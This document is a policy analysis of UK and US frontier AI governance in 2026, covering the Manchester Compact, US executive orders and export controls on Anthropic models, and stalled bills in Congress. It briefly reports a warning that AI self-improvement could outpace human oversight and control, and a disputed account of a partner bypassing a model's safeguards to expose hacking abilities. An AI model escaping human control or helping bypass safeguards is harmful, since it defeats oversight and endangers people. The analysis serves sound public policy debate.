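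The committee does not think separate fixes for these gaps would be enough, and suggests that Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The general duty would resemble the one employers already have under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable. It could cover dangers that legislators had not foreseen, whereas a list of required tests would become outdated. But developers would be less certain what they had to do, and courts would have to judge precautions in a field where experts still disagree about what works.

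A bill that satisfied one committee could leave the other's main concerns untouched. Statutory access and a power to stop would not help a worker treated unfairly by an ordinary scheduling system. One law could cover both problems, but it would be much larger than the one in Labour's manifesto and would probably have more opponents.

A third proposal in Parliament is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill about AI far more capable than humans. It would need the government's support to pass, and it has little chance of that because ministers currently oppose the UK acting alone.

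### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

Burnham set out the government's alternative on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. The day before, he had received the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the committee exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

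The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence showed this was speeding up development. If AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, this would be "recursive self-improvement". They wrote that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

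The directors described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham went further, telling MPs that self-improvement without humans appeared to have come a lot closer in recent months. According to the transcript, this was his own comment, although some news reports attributed it to the letter. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

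Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails, which Burnham described to MPs in slightly different words.

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
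- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies.
- AI for good: developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The second and third guardrails closely match the gaps in incident reporting and verification that the business committee identified. Byrne welcomed them but asked whether companies would go along with them, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's review of how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace and had told him that governments needed to intervene.

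AISI is to publish more detail on international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami at which Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee could help settle disagreements between departments, which are part of the reason the UK has not passed an AI bill, but it creates no duties for developers.

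When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. He said the cyber bill offered a way to add some requirements but did not deal with all the challenges of AI. Business Quarter reports that the government has set no date for a dedicated bill.

### Would Britain lose access to the models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He warned that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasoned that companies develop most frontier AI in the United States and China, which limits what British legislation can achieve.

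Byrne responds, according to Constantin, that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported cars and medicines. The EU has done it with AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its Code of Practice. Complying with similar British rules should cost them relatively little, since they already have to prepare much of the evidence for the EU.

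Reynolds still has a point about bargaining power. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company has more to lose by leaving the EU. The European rules also let a provider release a model without official approval. If a British regulator could delay a release, companies might launch elsewhere first, or the White House might intervene again.

But AISI lost its early access in September even though Britain had passed no law that might have provoked the White House. Avoiding legislation therefore does not guarantee access. It may make losing access less likely, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much.

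Reynolds's position is also in some tension with Burnham's. Six days earlier, Burnham had made independent verification one of the four guardrails. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said testing before release should become the norm. The government can support testing as an international norm while opposing a British duty, but it will have to explain what would make companies comply if no country puts the norm into law.

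### What a compact could add

Britain alone cannot stop a developer from avoiding independent testing by leaving its market. If a compact committed all G20 members to require testing, leaving one of their markets would not be enough to avoid it, and no member would have to fear acting first. Common standards would also let one country rely on another's tests. In February 2026, executives from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee's inquiry that they would welcome more global harmonisation, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Their support is useful, but it is easy for companies to endorse global rules that may take years to agree.

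The G20 cannot make law. Its leaders usually issue declarations by consensus, and a declaration would not oblige OpenAI to report an incident. Each government would still have to turn the principles into domestic rules, so Britain would need legislation even if the compact fully succeeded. The business committee has asked for evidence on a global convention, which could bind governments under international law, but it also wants domestic measures in the short and medium term.

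The proposal's success depends heavily on the United States, where most of the leading frontier AI developers are based. At the United Nations in September 2025, a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Burnham seems to have shaped the proposal with this in mind. He presented it as the start of a conversation and credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump. The other G20 members could proceed without the United States, as they did when it boycotted their 2025 summit in Johannesburg, but an agreement on frontier AI would then achieve much less.

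China has been more willing to sign international statements on AI. It endorsed the declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and Paris in 2025, and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But signing a statement is much easier than letting foreign experts into a laboratory. Burnham's fourth guardrail could also be awkward for Beijing, because keeping powerful models away from bad actors is hard to reconcile with publishing their weights, as many Chinese developers do. The American government might object to this guardrail too, since the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged open models.

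### The cost of waiting

G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. Even that date may be optimistic, since Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judges from Burnham's first four months in office that his timeline could shift dramatically.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has already spent more than a year in Parliament. If the leaders reach agreement on time and the government introduces an AI bill in early 2028, the AI bill would become law in spring 2029 at the same pace, only months before the latest date for the next general election. Ministers would then have to write the detailed rules, so developers might not have any new duties until at least five years after Labour promised them. AI is developing faster than this. AISI has just found that two OpenAI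 tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

The government could pass only part of the business committee's list. Reynolds's warning applies most strongly to compulsory testing and a power to stop releases, because these could delay a product or bring Britain into conflict with the White House. It applies much less to incident reporting, which the EU and California already require, and hardly at all to protecting whistleblowers who work in Britain. Parliament could legislate on the last two now and leave compulsory testing until other countries had agreed to it. Developers would then have some duties even if the compact failed, and Britain could point to a working law when it asked other governments to accept the same principles.

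## What has the US federal executive done about frontier AI?

US policy on frontier AI has reversed twice since 2023. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from developers and then required reports on their largest models. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025 and promised to leave the industry alone. In June 2026, however, his administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for almost three weeks and got OpenAI to limit a release, without a new law from Congress.

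### Biden's commitments and reporting rule

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release with help from outside experts, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. No statute required these measures, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could in theory have acted against a company that broke its public promises. The commitments' loose wording would have made that difficult.

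Biden turned part of this into a legal duty with Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

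Of the two hypothetical models described earlier, only Model B (1.8 × 10^26 operations) would have been reportable. Even for Model B, the department could not have demanded a particular test result or delayed the release.

The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun to compel these reports. That September, the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

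### From a safety institute to CAISI

Biden's Commerce Department had also set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, the Congressional Research Service notes, and they left out other frontier developers. Some of those developers later agreed to testing too, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

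The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign models. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Like Britain's AISI, CAISI tests models by agreement and cannot stop a release.

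The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept this approach. Trump had ordered the plan in his first week back in office, and it recommended more than 90 federal actions, mostly to speed up AI development and data centre construction. Under the plan, CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan was a statement of policy, so it created no duties for companies. In December 2025, Trump followed it with an order against state AI laws.

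At the start of 2026, a developer could therefore train and release a model of any size without telling the federal government.

### The order of June 2026

The administration's view of frontier models changed after Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual hacking abilities in April 2026. Drafts of a new executive order that circulated in May asked developers to give the government up to 90 days' access before release, which Trump cut to 30 days in the final version, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut a minor win for the technology industry and found the rest of the order much the same as the drafts.

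Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
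3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe it as a period before public release.

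A benchmark of hacking ability avoids one problem with Biden's threshold, because it measures what a model can do instead of how much computation was used to train it. But it covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers, and gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consultative role.

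Unlike Biden, Trump did not rely on any particular statute. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not have lawfully imposed a licensing system this way anyway, because it would have needed an existing or new statute.

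The Congressional Research Service noted that developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. For example, it told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI, but the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for one.

### The export controls on Anthropic

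Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

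The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is much less clear that the regulations cover the use of a chatbot. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a person who uses Fable over the internet receives only answers to prompts, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service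 outside the regulations. Another difficulty is that the letter restricted users from every country, although the provision it cited concerns military intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China.

The department could respond that access to a model amounts to release, because foreign companies can copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly excludes compiled code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build hacking tools.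 That might justify controls on particular answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face. However, the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

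The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would halt nearly all new frontier models. Both sides had an interest in their version,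 and the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not judge between them.

Some critics suspected that the export controls were retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with the company since February, after a dispute over the military's use of Claude, and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government probably acted more to hurt a company it disliked than out of worry about the model.

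The department first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

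### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day, but after it showed the model to the government, officials asked for a limited preview. OpenAI gave the government the participants' names. The company complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

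This episode weakens the theory that the June controls were only a vendetta against Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took it as a sign of a new policy for the whole industry. However, the government gave Anthropic a binding order after it had launched its models, whereas it made a request to OpenAI before launch and has cited no legal power for that request.

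### The framework that nobody can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things:

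- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies join the vulnerability clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents that identify the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government had to provide an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

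The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that other statutes protect, and privileged or deliberative communications within government. It has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. Its case for hiding how long a review takes or who makes the decision seems weaker. Courts have generally not let agencies use the exemption for deliberations to conceal a policy they have adopted, so Protect Democracy may still obtain part of the text.

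Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October) which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had already faced the last problem in September, when AISI temporarily lost its early access to new models at the White House's request.

### Is this a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models. Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article, concedes that no single measure amounts to licensing, but argues that the administration sets the standard models must meet, has a say in who gets them early, and can influence when the public gets them. He says companies go along with its requests because they have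 seen what happened to Anthropic.

Lutnick's own words support this. When the controls ended, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. The argument has supporters on the left, such as the Center for American Progress, and on the right, where the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of approval behind a voluntary programme.

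Trump expressly disclaimed licensing in section 3(c) of the order. A developer that withholds its model from the government does not violate the order, and OpenAI chose to cooperate in June. The administration has publicly imposed a binding restriction on only one company, and it lifted that restriction after 18 days.

However, the disclaimer only prevents officials from using section 3 of the order to justify a licence. It does not take away their powers under other laws, which another section of the order expressly preserves. The June letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement under export law, so it probably did not contradict the order.

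In practice, the leading American developers now appear to need the administration's agreement before a major release. The White House's request in September is further evidence of this, because the White House assumed in it that federal agencies would review new models before others saw them. The system is still weaker than a licensing statute, because a company that refused would break no AI law and the government would have to defend its use of export controls in court. No leading developer has yet tested this, perhaps because it could lose more from weeks without its best model than it would gain from a lawsuit.

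### What a statute would add

A licensing statute could be stricter than the current system and still be fairer to developers, because they would know the rules.

| | Under a typical licensing statute | Under the federal system in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The law or a regulator publishes them | The benchmark is classified and the framework is secret |
| Deadlines | The regulator must decide by a set date | The order allows up to 30 days' access, but no public rule limits how long officials can ask a developer to wait |
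| Appeal | The company gets written reasons and can go to court | The order creates no enforceable rights, and export law is exempt from most ordinary judicial review |
| Permanence | The rules last until the legislature changes them | The president can revoke the order at any time, and Commerce can restore the controls on Anthropic |

The lack of an appeal matters most when a company agrees to a request. OpenAI disliked the process in June but had no formal decision to challenge. If officials had asked it to wait six months, it would have had to accept the delay or risk an order like Anthropic's.

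Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Officials could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute worries that a government that controls a company's access to the market can extract concessions from it, including on what its models may output. There is no public evidence that the administration has used the framework in these ways, but the framework is secret, so the public might not know if it had.

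Executive action has the clear advantage of speed. The Commerce Department could restrict Fable within hours, while a statute would take months or years to pass and might set a threshold that soon became outdated, as the EU's arguably has. But the department had no milder measure ready. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. A regulator with a wider range of powers might have required Anthropic to fix a filter or suspend one feature instead of cutting off every user.

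Several critics of the June action want the government to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should have this power if it came with a statutory process that was transparent and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power days before the letter arrived, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

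### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's changing statements

Trump's public statements on AI varied in autumn 2026. On 14 September, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By then, his administration had restricted two models on security grounds and written a secret framework for reviewing others.

Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. He had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, co-leads the task force with the chairman of the FTC, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators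 of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

A presidential task force can coordinate agencies and recommend policies, but it has no legal power over developers beyond what its members' agencies already have. For example, the FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about its model's safety, but it has no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it describes honestly.

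In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Trump had thus become more willing to acknowledge the risks, but remained opposed to strong rules. His statements are a poor guide to what his administration will do, since its most forceful intervention came three months before he called the risks a hoax. A developer planning a release in December 2026 would learn more by asking officials at the NSA and the Commerce Department, who can share details of the framework that are withheld from the public.

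## Why has the US Congress not passed a law on frontier AI?

Congress has debated frontier AI since 2023 but has not passed a law on it. At first, members could not agree on which harms to address, and party leaders treated none of the proposals as urgent. Since 2025, members have also fought over preemption. Republican leaders want federal law to displace state AI laws, while most Democrats and some Republicans refuse to give up those laws without strong federal rules in return.

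### Forums and frameworks, 2023–2024

In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private forums on AI with technology executives, researchers, trade unions and civil rights groups. He asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

Senators had very different ideas about the government's role in regulating frontier AI. In September 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of models such as GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent body. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed overseeing only the most powerful models, and only for the risk that they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

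In May 2024, Schumer's working group published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, but left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. That July, the Senate commerce committee approved a modest bill to write the US AI Safety Institute into law, but the bill then stalled. All the unfinished bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

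### Two attempts at preemption in 2025

The next Congress, with Republican majorities in both chambers, began by trying to limit regulation. In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a clause to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it.

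In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states enforcing such laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared it would undermine state laws protecting children and musicians. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the proposed pause shrank from ten years to five before senators removed it. Blackburn had helped negotiate the five-year version but turned against it and forced a vote on removing the clause, which she won by 99 to 1 on 1 July. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause after his deal with Blackburn collapsed.

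Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. Trump supported the idea, but Democrats and some Republicans objected, and negotiators left the language out of the final bill. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, six days before the Senate passed the bill.

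### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Trump sent Congress a legislative framework for AI. He asked for a federal standard that would override state laws, support the industry and keep some safeguards, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) reports. Members still had to write a bill and find the votes for it, while also dealing with the Iran war, government funding and the approaching midterm elections.

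Blackburn offered a much broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her discussion draft combined national AI rules with causes she had championed for years, including child safety online, performers' rights over their voices and likenesses, and repeal of the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Each of these causes had supporters in both parties, but each also added opponents to a bill that already had many. Neither Blackburn's draft nor the White House framework has become law.

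### The Great American AI Act

The most serious attempt so far is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, they argued that AI rules would last only if both parties wrote them.

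The frontier provisions applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fell on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would have had to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- publish their risk assessments when they released a new model;
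- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger;
- hire a licensed outside auditor every six months.

Under the discussion draft, companies could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI, which has no statute of its own, would have gained one, along with $100 million a year and authority to write detailed rules.

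Those rules could have made the draft stronger than the state laws from which much of its wording came. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a safety framework that is vague about what it actually does. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for such documents. Bullock still found weaknesses in the draft, including no clear penalty for a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored its advice.

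In return, the draft would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It would have kept general laws and laws about how companies offer or use AI after a model's release. However, it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and safety testing before release, and many state laws affect those activities indirectly.

A state might ban chatbots from having sexual conversations with children. The ban would regulate a product that is already on the market, but if developers could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the ban regulates development. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing.

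The sponsors knew that the clause would affect more than laws on catastrophic risk. In a guide to the draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed laws that the clause would displace, including California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on marking AI-generated content.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

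| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier AI, jobs, education, cybersecurity and research | Frontier AI only |
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Outside checks | A licensed auditor every six months | A yearly audit for large developers, plus continuing assessment by a licensed body for the largest |
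| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Such a law would have given Anthropic a clear way to contest the June restrictions.

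The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses the danger that developers would choose the most lenient assessor. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its recommendations. But the standard for models is loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could defend a dangerous model by predicting great benefits for medicine. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a model with dangerous abilities that was trained with less compute might never be covered.

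LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still before House committees in September. That month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### What explains the whole period

The filibuster is the most familiar explanation for Congress's inaction. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and 2026, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party to pass most bills. But the filibuster cannot explain the defeat of the ten-year moratorium, which was in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

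Congress has legislated on other AI issues. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August. The tracker also lists a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, which passed the Senate in January 2026, and a package on children's online safety, including rules for chatbots, which passed the House in June.

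A budget bill can bypass the filibuster, but it may contain only provisions that mainly affect spending or revenue. Although Cruz could use one to threaten states' broadband money, it would be very hard to use one to make OpenAI report safety incidents. A frontier safety law therefore needs enough support in the Senate to overcome a filibuster by a determined minority.

Party leaders can also stop a bill by never scheduling a vote. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, NPR, 2026) found wider willingness to regulate AI that month, but no quick route to a law.

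Leaders gave frontier AI so little priority partly because members of Congress disagree about which harms matter. Almost all of them opposed non-consensual sexual images, and victims could describe what had happened to them. The harms from frontier AI are more varied, and some have not happened yet. Some Democrats care most about jobs, discrimination and electricity prices. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data centre construction until Congress requires federal review of AI products before release. Many Republicans are more concerned about children, or about chatbots they consider biased against conservatives. A bill on catastrophic risk can seem irrelevant to both groups.

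Supporters of frontier AI rules largely agree on what those rules should contain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures, including a published safety framework, that recur in American state bills and foreign laws. Congress has lacked a majority willing to put such rules ahead of its other concerns, and this has been a much bigger obstacle than finding the technical language.

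### What explains particular failures

Disagreement over preemption best explains the failures since 2025, but it explains little before then because states had hardly any frontier AI laws to displace. The moratorium and the defence bill language failed because they would have taken power from states while adding almost no federal rules. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, so the disagreement was not only between the parties.

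The June draft offered much more in return, but Democrats were split on whether it was enough. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Other critics were more receptive to the July bill. One response collected by Capitol Releases described it as a step in the right direction but called for state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, so a state's rules could lapse months before the federal ones applied.

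Democrats and Republicans both have a reason to wait for a better deal. Each new state law makes federal preemption more valuable to developers, which gives Democrats more bargaining power. Republicans who expect a friendlier Congress later may prefer no bill to one with strong federal duties. This makes compromise harder even when members of both parties would accept most of the safety provisions.

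President Trump's changing position also hurt the 2026 bills. He asked for light rules and preemption in March, then signed an order on hacking risks in June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. Broadband Breakfast reported that it was unclear whether the administration supported the draft. Without the president's backing, Republican members had little reason to risk a difficult vote. But a lack of presidential support cannot explain why Congress passed no frontier law in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden publicly asked it for bipartisan AI legislation.

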